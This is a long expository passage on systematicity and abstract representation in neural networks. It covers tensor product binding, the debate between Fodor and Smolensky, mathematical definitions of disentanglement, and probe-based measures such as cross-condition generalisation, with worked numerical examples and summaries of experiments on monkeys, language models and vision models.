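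This standard poses a problem for the coffee remainder. In Smolensky's imagined network, the remainder's five features are all active whenever the network represents a cup with coffee, but not all of them are active when it represents a can with coffee. The two representations therefore lack the shared part that the classical explanation of systematicity needs.

The other problem arises in networks whose units don't stand for separate features. Suppose two units have activations of 5 and 1 for a cup with coffee, and 3 and 2 for an empty cup. Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves 2 and −1, but neither unit has that activation when the network represents the cup with coffee, so the remainder exists only in the researcher's calculation. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a constituent that isn't there can't cause anything, so mental processes can't respond to it. They raised this objection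 to a more exact proposal by Smolensky, which does provide a shared part.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, uses one list of numbers for a concept and another for its role in a thought. The *tensor product* of the two lists, which contains every product of a number from the first and a number from the second, represents the concept in that role. To represent a whole thought, the network adds up the tensor products for all the concepts in it.

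For a two-by-two example, let John be 1, 3 and let the girl be 2, 1. Let the role of the one who loves be 1, 1, and the role of the one who is loved be 1, −1. (To keep the lists short, the example leaves out the verb, which would have a role of its own.) John as the lover is then 1×1, 1×1, 3×1, 3×1. The other combinations work in the same way:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
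| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The girl as loved | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves the girl** (sum) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| The girl as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| **The girl loves John** (sum) | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

If the network just added John's list to the girl's, it would get 3, 4 for both thoughts. With tensor products the two thoughts have different patterns, and a later stage can work out who plays which role. To find the lover in the first thought, it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover role, adds the products, and divides by 2 (the lover role multiplied by itself). This gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is John. The same steps with the other role give (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is the girl. Smolensky shows that a network can recover the parts exactly as long as the structure doesn't exceed its capacity. With two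 numbers per role, only two roles can be independent, so a third would interfere with the others.

John's contribution to the pattern also depends on context, since it is 1, 1, 3, 3 in one thought and 1, −1, 3, −3 in the other. Suppose a researcher studied only sentences in which John is the lover and built a probe with the weights 1, 1, 3, 3. John would add 20 to the probe's score in those sentences, but nothing in sentences where someone loves him. The probe would fail a transfer test even though the network uses the same list for John throughout. The weights 1, 0, 3, 0 would give John a score of 10 in both roles, but the first set of sentences gives the researcher no reason to prefer them.

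### Objections to tensor products

Neither John's list nor his contribution as the lover appears in 3, −1, 4, 2. John is therefore not a classical constituent of this pattern, as Fodor and McLaughlin define the term. According to Aydede, they accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has parts with a representation of something that has parts. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, agrees that the parts are absent, except occasionally by accident, but counts their absence in Smolensky's favor. If no step in the network's processing corresponds to handling the symbol "John", the network isn't just running a symbol system on different hardware.

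Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a list of numbers has no unique set of parts. The pattern 3, −1, 4, 2 is the sum of the two contributions in the table, but also of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2, −1, 4, 2, and of endless other pairs. Guarini replies that a symbol system also needs a mechanism to split a sentence into words at the spaces, and that a network can have connections that pick out the right parts. This is a good reply if the network has such connections.

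The claim that absent parts can have no effects is logically false, as the example shows. To turn the pattern for "John loves the girl" into the pattern for "the girl loves John", a network only needs to reverse the signs of units 2 and 4. The same operation exchanges the roles of any two people, whatever their lists, so the network's processing can respond to the structure of the thought without first producing the list for John or for the girl.

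### Chalmers' experiment

The philosopher David Chalmers tested whether networks can learn to work like this. He trained one network to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to recover the words from them. All the sentences had the form "John loves Michael" or "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words in each of three positions, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He then trained a second network on 75 pairs to turn the numbers for an active sentence into those for the matching passive sentence. It got all of the other 50 active sentences right. He got the same perfect result for the change from passive to active.

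A network that had only memorised 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the other 50, so this is good evidence that the network had learned the structure of the sentences. The test was not very demanding, though. The first network had learned to compress all 250 sentences, including those in the test. The second network trained on 75 of the 125 combinations, which almost certainly included every word in every position. It had to handle new combinations, but not a name it had seen only as the subject. Chalmers himself says the experiment does not model how people learn, since nobody needs to hear more than half of all possible sentences to master the passive.

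He also concludes that the second network transformed the sentences directly, without extracting the names first. This matters because he concedes that a network that always extracted the parts first would essentially be implementing a symbol system. But correct outputs don't show that the network skipped this step, since its middle layer of 13 units could have separated the names. To find out, someone would have to examine or change the activity in that layer.

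### A flaw in the original argument

Chalmers also found a logical flaw in the 1988 article. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised a network with one unit per concept, then said that nothing relevant would change if each concept were a pattern over many units. If that were true, no network could combine concepts properly. But everyone in the dispute agreed that a network can run a symbol system, and Chalmers added that the human brain is much like a network.

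He thinks the mistake was to assume that each concept has a fixed place in the network. A computer can store a symbol in different memory locations at different times, which is how the symbol enters into different structures. A pattern in a network can move in a similar way if it varies with context. On this view, context-dependence lets a network represent who loves whom. Chalmers doesn't think it is enough by itself, because the earliest networks had context-dependent patterns but didn't use them in the right way.

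*Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, Chalmers and others don't refute their conclusion. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* found no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that networks explain systematicity in a non-classical way.

### Whether systematicity has to be a law

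Fodor and McLaughlin granted that Smolensky could perhaps build a network that can represent John loving the girl only if it can also represent the girl loving John. But he could equally well build one that can represent John loving the girl only if it can represent some unrelated state of affairs. They argued that because all human minds are systematic in the first way, a theory should explain why this is a law, whereas connectionism allows it to be an accident.

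Chalmers replies that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. For it not to be an accident, normal development has to lead to the right wiring under a range of conditions. He admits that connectionists had shown only which kinds of network are systematic, not why a developing mind would become one of them. Guarini answers that "connectionism" is too broad a category. A network that can form any tensor product of its concepts and roles is bound to be systematic, whatever is true of other networks. Hadley points out that if Fodor and McLaughlin's argument works against Smolensky, hardly any other network of the time would fare better.

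Their demand is reasonable for theories of the human mind, and Chalmers' answer leaves development largely unexplained. The demand has much less force for the door network, because we want to know whether that particular network can combine doors with buildings systematically, and it doesn't matter whether a different network might have failed to.

### Aydede's reply to both sides

Aydede takes the classical view's two conditions from Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition. Complex representations must have simpler constituents, and their meaning must depend on what those constituents mean and how they fit together. Mental processes must also be sensitive to this structure. Neither condition requires the constituents to be physically present in the whole. Fodor and McLaughlin added that requirement because they believed that processing could not be sensitive to structure without it. Aydede regards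 that belief as an empirical claim for which they offered no argument beyond asking how else it could work. He says nobody knew whether it was true.

If it is false, the connectionists also lose their claim to offer an alternative to the classical view. According to Aydede, a network that meets both conditions would have a language of thought, even if its symbols took an unfamiliar form. Smolensky would still be right about what networks can do.

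Smolensky still saw a real difference. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, he describes his program as computing the functions that symbols were supposed to explain, without computing over the symbols. He and Aydede disagree partly over a label, which doesn't affect the question about doors. A network meets the condition they both care about if its processing is sensitive to a door constituent in every building.

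The original opponents never reached agreement. Smolensky eventually announced that he had solved the problem of compositionality in principle, by using lists of numbers to encode the tree diagrams linguists use for sentences. Fodor (1997) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that the solution "still doesn't work". The network doesn't manipulate the trees, which are only part of Smolensky's description of it, so the old question of whether such structures have a causal role arises again. More recently, Piccinini has argued in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that evidence about the nervous system rules out the classical version of the language of thought and supports a non-classical one.

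### What later processing responds to

Tensor products show that a representation can vary with context and still support systematic thought, but they don't show this for Smolensky's coffee example. In a tensor product, the pattern for John changes with his role according to a rule, and every variant is computed from the same list of numbers. Smolensky gives no such rule for coffee in cups, cans and trees, and there may not be one. Without a rule, a network's coffee patterns could merely resemble each other, and the network could treat coffee the same way in similar settings but not in dissimilar ones.

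To test whether a network represents a door the same way in different buildings, a researcher could subtract its pattern for a church without a door from its pattern for the same church with a door, then add the difference to its pattern for a blank office wall. If the network then treats the office as having a door, and the transfer also works between other pairs of buildings, the network has something close to Fodor's recurring symbol. If the transfer works only between similar buildings, its door patterns are a family of related patterns, like Smolensky's coffee patterns.

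Failure would be harder to interpret. In the tensor product example, John's contribution as the lover can represent him as the one loved only after one reverses the signs of units 2 and 4. A door remainder might likewise need a systematic adjustment before it works in an office. If one adjustment, found with a few known objects, also worked for doors, the church and office patterns would be forms of one representation. If every object needed its own adjustment, the rule would just be a list of special cases.

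## Mathematical definitions of an abstract representation

A door changes a network's activations whether it appears in a church or an office. To say that the network represents doors in the same way in both places, we need to define how similar the two changes must be. Researchers have proposed two kinds of definition. In machine learning, a *disentangled* representation encodes separate properties of the world in separate parts. In neuroscience, a representation of a property is *abstract* if a simple classifier trained to detect the property in some contexts also detects it in others.

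### Separating the factors behind an image

The presence of a door, the style of the building and the light all affect the same pixels in a photograph. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes that networks should disentangle such factors, and distinguishes this from learning invariant features. A door feature that is invariant to style discards information about style. That is fine for finding doors, but the same network may later need the information for another task. The review therefore recommends separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical.

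Bengio's later paper, *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), explains what it means for factors to be separated. A simple transformation, preferably a linear one, should recover each factor, ideally from only a few elements of the representation. This definition is still informal because it doesn't determine what the factors are. For example, we could describe doors by their height and width, or equally well by their area and proportions.

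*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from changes instead of factors. Its example is a grid with one object on it, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change color. An object that moves off one edge comes back at the opposite edge, and the colors also form a circle. These changes form a mathematical *group*, which roughly means that one can make any two of them in succession and undo any of them. The group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and color changes.

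A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it has three independent parts and each kind of change affects only one of them. The changes in the representation must also mirror the changes in the world. If *f* turns a state of the world *w* into its representation, and *g* is a change, then

*f*(*g*·*w*) = *g*·*f*(*w*)

In other words, moving the object and then representing the result must give the same list of numbers as representing the object first and then making the matching change to the list. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, the representation works like three dials. On a grid with four columns, each step to the right gives the first dial a quarter turn and leaves the other two unchanged, so four steps return the first dial to its starting position. Turning a dial is a linear operation, so this representation also meets their stricter definition of a *linear*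 disentangled representation.

Some properties, such as rotations in three dimensions, cannot be disentangled. If you turn a book by 90 degrees around one axis and then around another, it ends up in a different orientation than if you reverse the order. Because the order matters, these rotations don't split into three independent subgroups, and a network needs a single part for all of them. If a network's pattern for one angle depended on the other angles, the cause would be geometry, not a defect in the network.

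The definition also depends on how we split the world into properties. A representation with one part for position and one for color is disentangled if position is a single property, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position are separate properties. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a *natural* split and leave finding it to others. They suggest that an agent might discover it by acting and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that an agent must interact with its environment to learn a disentangled representation.

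This dependence matters for the door network. Suppose one unit is on for Gothic buildings with a door and modern buildings without one, a property we can call *matching*, and another is on for Gothic buildings. Together, the units carry all the information about doors and style. They are even disentangled if we split the changes in an odd way, into adding or removing a door, which changes only the first unit, and changing both the door and the style, which changes only the second. We can reject this representation only by assuming that having a door is a natural property and matching is not.

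### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

A network trained only on unlabelled photographs cannot use that assumption. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that disentanglement cannot be guaranteed without it.

For a simple case, let *a* be the height of a door and *b* the brightness of the wall, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose they are independent and each follows a bell curve. Now define two other quantities:

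*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2

If *a* and *b* are both 1, then *u* is 1.41 and *v* is 0. If the door is taller, so that *a* is 2 while *b* stays at 1, then *u* is 2.12 and *v* is 0.71. Changing one real factor changes both new quantities. But *u* and *v* are also independent, and follow the same bell curve as *a* and *b*, so a world that varied *u* and *v* independently would produce the same photographs equally often. The photographs alone therefore give no basis for choosing *a* and *b* over *u* and *v*, and whatever a method finds from them will be entangled with respect to at least one of the two pairs.

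The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, because one can transform each factor so that its distribution is a bell curve, mix the factors as above and then reverse the transformation. There are infinitely many such mixtures.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real photographs may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. But independence is not enough to identify the right factors, so researchers have to build in further assumptions about both the method and the data, or provide labels.

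They also trained more than 12,000 networks to test how well six existing methods worked. Each network was trained to compress simple images, such as drawings of cars or colored shapes, into ten numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Each method used a different penalty meant to make the numbers vary independently. They tested each method at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images, with 50 random starting points for each combination, and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement.

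On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point. A network with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a luckier start. The researchers also took the setting that had scored best on one set of images and compared the resulting network with a randomly chosen one. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7 percent of the time when the images and the measure stayed the same, 59.3 percent when only the images changed, and 54.9 percent when both changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the measures do not always agree about what is disentangled.

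The networks were small and the images artificial, so the percentages may not apply to today's large models. But if two networks with the same design and training data can differ this much, we can't tell from the door network's training whether it separates doors from style. We have to measure the network itself, using photographs labeled for both.

### Two measures from neuroscience

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) proposed two such measures. Both start from a property the researcher chose and labelled, so they avoid the problem Locatello and colleagues identified.

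To measure *cross-condition generalisation performance*, or CCGP, a researcher trains a linear classifier to recognise a property in some conditions, tests it in conditions left out of the training, and averages the accuracy over the possible ways of choosing the training conditions. This is a transfer test, whereas ordinary testing uses new examples of the training conditions. Bernardi and colleagues call a property abstract if its CCGP differs significantly from the value expected if the conditions had random positions in the space of activations.

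The *parallelism score* does not need a classifier. The researcher subtracts the average activations without the property from those with it, once in each context, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

cos θ = (**d**₁·**d**₂) / (|**d**₁| |**d**₂|)

Here **d**₁ and **d**₂ are the differences, and |**d**| is the length of **d**. The cosine is 1 if the differences point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With more than two contexts, the researcher averages the cosines over all pairs. Bernardi and colleagues did not want to assume which conditions correspond to each other, so they tried every way of pairing them and reported the highest average.

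### A worked example

Suppose three units represent each photograph, and in Gothic scenes their activations are 0, 1, 0 without a door and 1, 1, 0 with one. A probe trained on these scenes predicts a door when the first activation exceeds 0.5. The table compares four possible representations of the modern scenes. The transfer column gives the Gothic probe's accuracy on modern scenes, and the last column gives the best accuracy a linear probe can reach when trained and tested on both styles.

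| Version | Modern, no door | Modern, door | Cosine | Transfer | Both styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Tilted | 0, −1, 0 | 0.6, −1, 0.8 | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Perpendicular | 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed | 1, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 0 | −1 | 0% | 75% |

These results are for transfer in one direction, but a probe trained on the two modern points, with its boundary halfway between them, would get the same four results on Gothic scenes. They are therefore also the CCGP values as *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) defines them, with the other properties held fixed during training. Bernardi and colleagues average over more ways of choosing the training conditions.

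The parallel version is factorised because a door adds (1, 0, 0) in both styles. The probe still transfers perfectly in the tilted version, but the modern door exceeds the threshold by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the parallel version. If the first number varied between photographs around these values with a standard deviation of 0.25, the probe would miss about 34 percent of modern doors in the tilted version and about 2 percent in the parallel one.

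In the perpendicular version, a modern door does not affect the first unit. The Gothic probe therefore outputs "no door" for every modern scene, which is correct for half of them. But a probe trained on both styles can add the values of the first and third units, which gives 1 for scenes with a door and 0 for scenes without one, so it is perfectly accurate even though the two signals are unrelated.

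In the reversed version, the Gothic probe is always wrong. Here the first unit represents matching, the odd property from the grid-world discussion. No linear probe can fit both styles, because the activations for the two doors add up to (1, 0, 0), and so do those for the two doorless scenes. Whatever weights a probe uses, the two doors' scores have the same total as the two doorless scenes' scores, so the probe can't score both doors above a threshold and both doorless scenes below it.

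A milder reversal seems to occur in people. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained to distinguish left from right using brain activity related to a person's own position on a screen. Its CCGP was 0.73 for the position of the prey the person had chosen to pursue, but 0.32 for prey they had not chosen. Chance was 0.5, so the second result suggests that the brain represented the person's own position and the unchosen prey's position along a common line but in opposite directions.

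So high accuracy on a mixture of contexts can't show that a representation is abstract. The test has to use a context left out of training. Failed transfer isn't conclusive either. Suppose the modern scenes were 1, −1, 0 without a door and 2, −1, 0 with one. A door again adds 1, 0, 0 in both styles, so the cosine is 1. But the modern style also raises the first unit, which puts both modern scenes above the Gothic threshold, so transfer is only 50 percent. Bernardi and colleagues warn of this problem, which arises when the directions for two properties are not perpendicular. They also point out that transfer can fail because of noise, or because the test conditions lie much closer together than the training ones.

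### What the measures found in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues showed two monkeys one of four images at a time. For each image, the monkey had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning, and every image required the opposite response. Once the monkeys had discovered the change with one or more images, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had apparently worked out that all the rules had changed.

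The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, all three areas represented the current set of rules in an abstract format. Shortly after it appeared, a classifier trained on all conditions could still identify the rules from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy. But CCGP there was at chance, meaning that a classifier trained in some conditions could not identify the rules in others, as in the perpendicular version above.

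CCGP for the rules was lower when the monkeys made mistakes than when they responded correctly, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly in any of these areas. But it also fell in the prefrontal areas, by 0.063 and 0.053, and missed significance there because the estimates were much noisier. This weakens the evidence that the format of the information mattered and its mere presence did not. The researchers also note that the monkeys could in principle have used a large table of possible sequences of trials, which wouldn't require an abstract representation of the rules.

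The brain's representations were abstract but not perfectly factorised. The eight kinds of trial can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and linear classifiers could recover nearly all of these divisions, more than a perfectly factorised representation with the same CCGP would have allowed. The tilted version of the door example shows how. The Gothic probe still works on it, but because the modern door sticks out along the third coordinate, a linear probe can also separate the matching scenes from the others, which it cannot do in the parallel version. Some context-entanglement can therefore be useful by letting simple later stages respond to particular combinations.

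A similar pattern appeared in a small artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. In the last layer before the output, linear classifiers could recover all 35 divisions of the digits almost perfectly. But only the two divisions the network had learned to report had a CCGP significantly above that of a random arrangement.

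### Language and vision models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave models from the Llama and Qwen families a text version of the monkeys' task. The models saw nonsense words such as "baf" and chose "left" or "right", and the correct answers all switched from time to time. Zeng and Wang separated the sessions in which a model answered above chance immediately after its first error from the rest. They then tested whether a classifier trained to identify the current rules from one pair of words could identify them from another.

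| | No inference | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding of the rules | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP for the rules | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score for the rules | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The identity of the word, by contrast, had a CCGP of about 0.99 in both kinds of session. Successful inference therefore coincided with a more reusable representation of the rules, especially in the later layers. But ordinary decoding improved nearly as much as CCGP, so part of the difference may be that the models had more information about which rules applied. The parallelism score was only about 0.5 when CCGP was 0.85, so useful transfer doesn't require nearly parallel differences.

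Zeng and Wang also trained models to make these differences more parallel, without training them to predict the text of the task. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 percent. Doing this only in the early layers had little effect. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between sessions that the geometry matters. But the training used labels for the rules, responses and outcomes, so the models may have benefited from learning which situations belonged together. Ordinary training on sequences from the task raised the share to 76.1 percent and also made the differences more parallel.

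Why should training produce parallel differences in the first place? Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked this out exactly for a simplified network with two properties, such as shape and color. Their "abstraction score" is the cosine defined above. To see how it behaves, split each door difference into a part common to both styles and a part specific to one style. In the tilted version, the differences are 1, 0, 0 and 0.6, 0, 0.8. Their average, 0.8, 0, 0.4, is the common part and has a squared length of 0.8. The specific part is what one must add to or subtract from the average to get each difference. It is 0.2, 0, −0.4, with a squared length of 0.2. If ν is the specific part's squared length divided by the common part's, here 0.25, the cosine is

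α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν) = 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

In a network with one inner layer and only linear operations, Yang and colleagues proved that ν ends up as the square root of the product of its values in the inputs and the target outputs. For example, ν is 1 in the photographs if doors in the two styles have perpendicular effects on the pixels. If ν is 0.04 in the targets, it ends up at 0.2 and the cosine at 0.67. If doors have the same effect on the targets in both styles, the cosine reaches 1 however different the doors look. A network can thus acquire a common door component just because it has to give the same answer for all doors.

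This guarantee fails for a common kind of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. With such units, the cosine can stay below 1 if the doors look different enough, even when the targets treat all doors alike. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on colored shapes, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

They also give an approximate error rate for a transferred probe, Φ(−*L*α/2σ), where *L* is the length of the difference in the new context, σ is the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With a length of 1 and noise of 0.25, the error is about 2 percent for the parallel version of the modern scenes, 12 percent for the tilted one, 50 percent for the perpendicular one and 98 percent for the reversed one. The formula assumes that someone first recentres the new data on the midpoint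 between doors and non-doors. Without recentring, the error for the tilted version is about 18 percent. Recentring also fixes the case where the modern style raises the first unit, but it requires suitable data from the new context, which may not be available in an unfamiliar setting.

The theory predicts that nonlinear steps inside a network make differences less parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4, a language model from Google, by replacing the nonlinear step just before the point of measurement with a step that left its input unchanged. The differences became more parallel for all 18 relations they tested, such as the one between English words and their Spanish translations. Transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

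Other researchers apply the same logic without using these names. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, found that one probe for truth trained on arithmetic worked very well on factual statements, while another trained on a different arithmetic task transferred poorly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "abstract" more loosely, for a feature in the image model CLIP that responds to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. This is some evidence of abstraction, but finding pictures of both kinds that activate a feature is a weaker test than training a probe on photographs and measuring its accuracy on cartoons.

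### A concept or a convenient format

A high parallelism score shows that a network represents a property in a format that simple classifiers can reuse, but a low score doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. The score applies to one layer at a time, and a later layer may combine different patterns, as with the left-facing and right-facing dogs. In the reversed version of the door example, one unit in the next layer could add the first two numbers and subtract 1, and another could add the first two numbers and flip the sign. If both output zero in place of negative results, the first is on only for Gothic doors and the second only for modern doors. A unit in the layer after that, which adds their outputs, is then on for every door and nothing else. The cosine is −1 in the original layer, 0 in the next and 1 in the last.

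One could reply that the format matters because anything that can recombine concepts needs it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) sets out three requirements for handling new combinations of properties, and proves that a representation can meet them only if each property adds its own component and the components for different properties are perpendicular. Current vision models only partly have this structure. The result fits well with Evans's Generality Constraint and makes abstraction more than a convenience for researchers. But it applies only to the representation that has to meet the requirements, so patterns in earlier layers could still be entangled.

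An abstract format is also not enough for a network to have a concept. The digit network represented odd and even numbers in an abstract format, since a classifier for them worked on digits left out of the classifier's training. But the network had only learned to put the shapes 1, 3, 5 and 7 in one group and 2, 4, 6 and 8 in another. Nothing in the network's training connected these groups with division by two or would have taught it that 10 is even. By most of the philosophical accounts of concepts, it did not have the concept of an even number. The measures also don't solve the problem of the orange basketballs. If all the doors in both styles had strong vertical edges and nothing else did, a direction that represented only vertical edges would have a cosine of 1 and perfect transfer.

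Neither measure tests whether the network uses the representation. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could decode the audience's expertise from a language model's activations, but that steering along the probe's direction did not change the model's answers as expected.

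## Controlled experiments with artificial data

To test whether a network that learned about doors from churches and offices can recognise the door of an igloo, a researcher has to know that the training data contained no igloo with a door. That is hard to establish for a network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, so many researchers generate their own pictures with a simple program. Because they choose the properties of every picture, they know its correct label and can withhold any combination of properties from training. They can also change one property and keep the rest the same, which is rarely possible with photographs.

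### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used such pictures in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* to test networks against most of Fodor's conditions for concepts. They wrote four unit tests, which are short checks that programmers run on one part of a program. They left out the condition that people learn many of their concepts, since few would dispute that networks learn.

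Each picture contained several small figures arranged in a row, a column or a ring. The figures were rectangles, ovals or polygons, with clean or fuzzy outlines. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with an invented name. For example, a "dax" was a row of clean ovals. Each class had 1,000 training pictures.

The researchers tested five encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of activations. One had learned to classify photographs, and two were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers trained the other two from scratch on the artificial pictures. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's activations to name the class, and linear probes to detect properties such as "oval". To remove a property, they used *iterative nullspace projection*, which removes a probe's direction, as in the church-door example, and can then repeat the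 process on what remains. The main results use a single round.

The property probes were trained on some of the classes and tested on the rest. In the harder setting, a layout probe was trained on only three classes, such as clean ovals in a row, a column or a ring. In the easier one, it was trained on 15 of the 18. The "unseen" classes were new only to the probes, because the naming classifier had been trained on all 18. The tests therefore measure whether a property has a common format across classes, not whether a network can handle a combination missing from its training data.

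The *grounding* test checks whether the classifier responds to the right properties. Lovering and Pavlick rendered 1,000 arrangements of figures in all 18 versions, so that two pictures could differ in shape alone. The classifiers labeled about 98 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. They then gave each class its own color in 99 percent of its training pictures and removed that link in the test pictures. The pretrained encoders still reached about 75 percent accuracy. People did worse than the networks on the original task. After 150 participants had seen three examples of each class, their majority answer was correct only 63 percent of the time, partly because the fuzzy outlines were hard to see.

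The second test checks whether different instances of a property belong to the same *type*, so that one detector works for all of them. Probes trained on three classes were right about 75 percent of the time on unseen classes, and probes trained on 15 did better. Guessing would give 33 percent for layout and shape, and 50 percent for outline. So a probe trained to detect "column" from ovals alone could usually recognise a column of rectangles, though much less reliably than a column of ovals, where accuracy was above 99 percent.

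To test whether the representations were *modular*, Lovering and Pavlick removed one property and reran all the probes. Accuracy fell to around chance for the removed property and mostly stayed above 75 percent for the others, a pass mark the researchers admit is arbitrary. When the removal tool was trained on only three classes, it sometimes damaged the other properties too.

All five encoders failed the *causal* test. If the classifier used the representation of layout, removing that representation should have made it confuse a dax with a "slup", which differs only in layout, but not with a "blick", which differs in shape. Instead, its accuracy on the removed property stayed far above chance.

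### Why the causal test failed

A representation can pass the modularity test and fail the causal one. Suppose units 1 and 2 both carry information about layout, the layout probe uses unit 1, and the naming classifier uses unit 2. Removing the direction that the probe uses sets unit 1 to zero. The probe then fails, as the modularity test requires, but the classifier still recognises every layout. The modularity test is also fairly easy to pass, because the removal tool and the probe are both linear classifiers trained on the same classes and are likely to find nearly the same direction.

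In this example, a second round of removal would find the copy in unit 2. But when Lovering and Pavlick ran more rounds, the classifier got worse at every property, including those they wanted to keep. The layout information it used may have been mixed with information about shape and outline, or repeated removal may be a crude method that destroys too much.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest another explanation. An encoder might represent "row of ovals" as a separate unit, alongside "row" and "oval", and the classifier might read only that unit. They looked for signs that the encoders built the combination from its parts in earlier layers. The parts became readable before the classes, and at most layers the error rate for classes was close to what the errors on the parts would predict. But until the final layer, the class errors and the part errors mostly occurred on different pictures. If the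 classifier were combining the same information that the probes read, it should also have misclassified a picture whose ovals the shape probe labelled as rectangles. This mismatch is inconclusive, because a probe and a classifier can guess differently from the same poor information.

The causal result is therefore weak evidence against concepts in these networks. Lovering and Pavlick say that they tested a whole system, including the removal tool, and that the same representations might do better or worse with newer methods that can make nonlinear changes. The researchers also added the naming classifier themselves, so even a successful removal would have shown what that classifier used, not how the encoder's own later layers treat a row of ovals.

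### Disentangled networks and missing combinations

The unit tests never gave a network a new combination of properties. Many researchers hoped that networks with disentangled representations would handle new combinations well. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this idea on *variational autoencoders*, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder redraws the picture from the list.

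One set of pictures showed a single white shape that varied in form, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers withheld pictures from training in three ways:

- one narrow combination of all five properties, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner
- every picture with a certain pair of values, such as all squares in the right half
- every picture with a certain value, such as anything in the right half.

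Squares in the right half are the closest match to doors in a new kind of building. The networks had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so they only had to combine a familiar shape with a familiar position. None of the six networks tested could do this, regardless of how disentangled they were, although all six could redraw the small ellipses. The more disentangled networks replaced the square with the most similar shape they had seen in that position, while the more entangled ones drew a blob in roughly the right place.

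No network had learned to separate the properties perfectly, but the remaining entanglement cannot be the only cause of the failure. When Montero and colleagues gave the true values of all five properties directly to a decoder, it still could not draw a square on the right.

Another task forced a network to recombine properties, such as by redrawing one picture with the shape from another. When only the narrow combination was missing from the training data, the error score (lower is better) was 37 in training and 14 in the test. The error rose from 50 in training to 346 in the test when one pair of values was missing, and from 32 to 19,139 when the whole right half was missing.

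Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, ran a much larger comparison of 17 training methods and more than 2,000 networks. The networks trained on about 30 percent of the possible pictures and had to report each picture's properties instead of redrawing it. All the methods did worse on the withheld pictures. But here disentanglement correlated with success (0.63). When the researchers gave the final readout a perfectly disentangled list of the true values, it generalised almost perfectly, explaining at least 99 percent of the variation.

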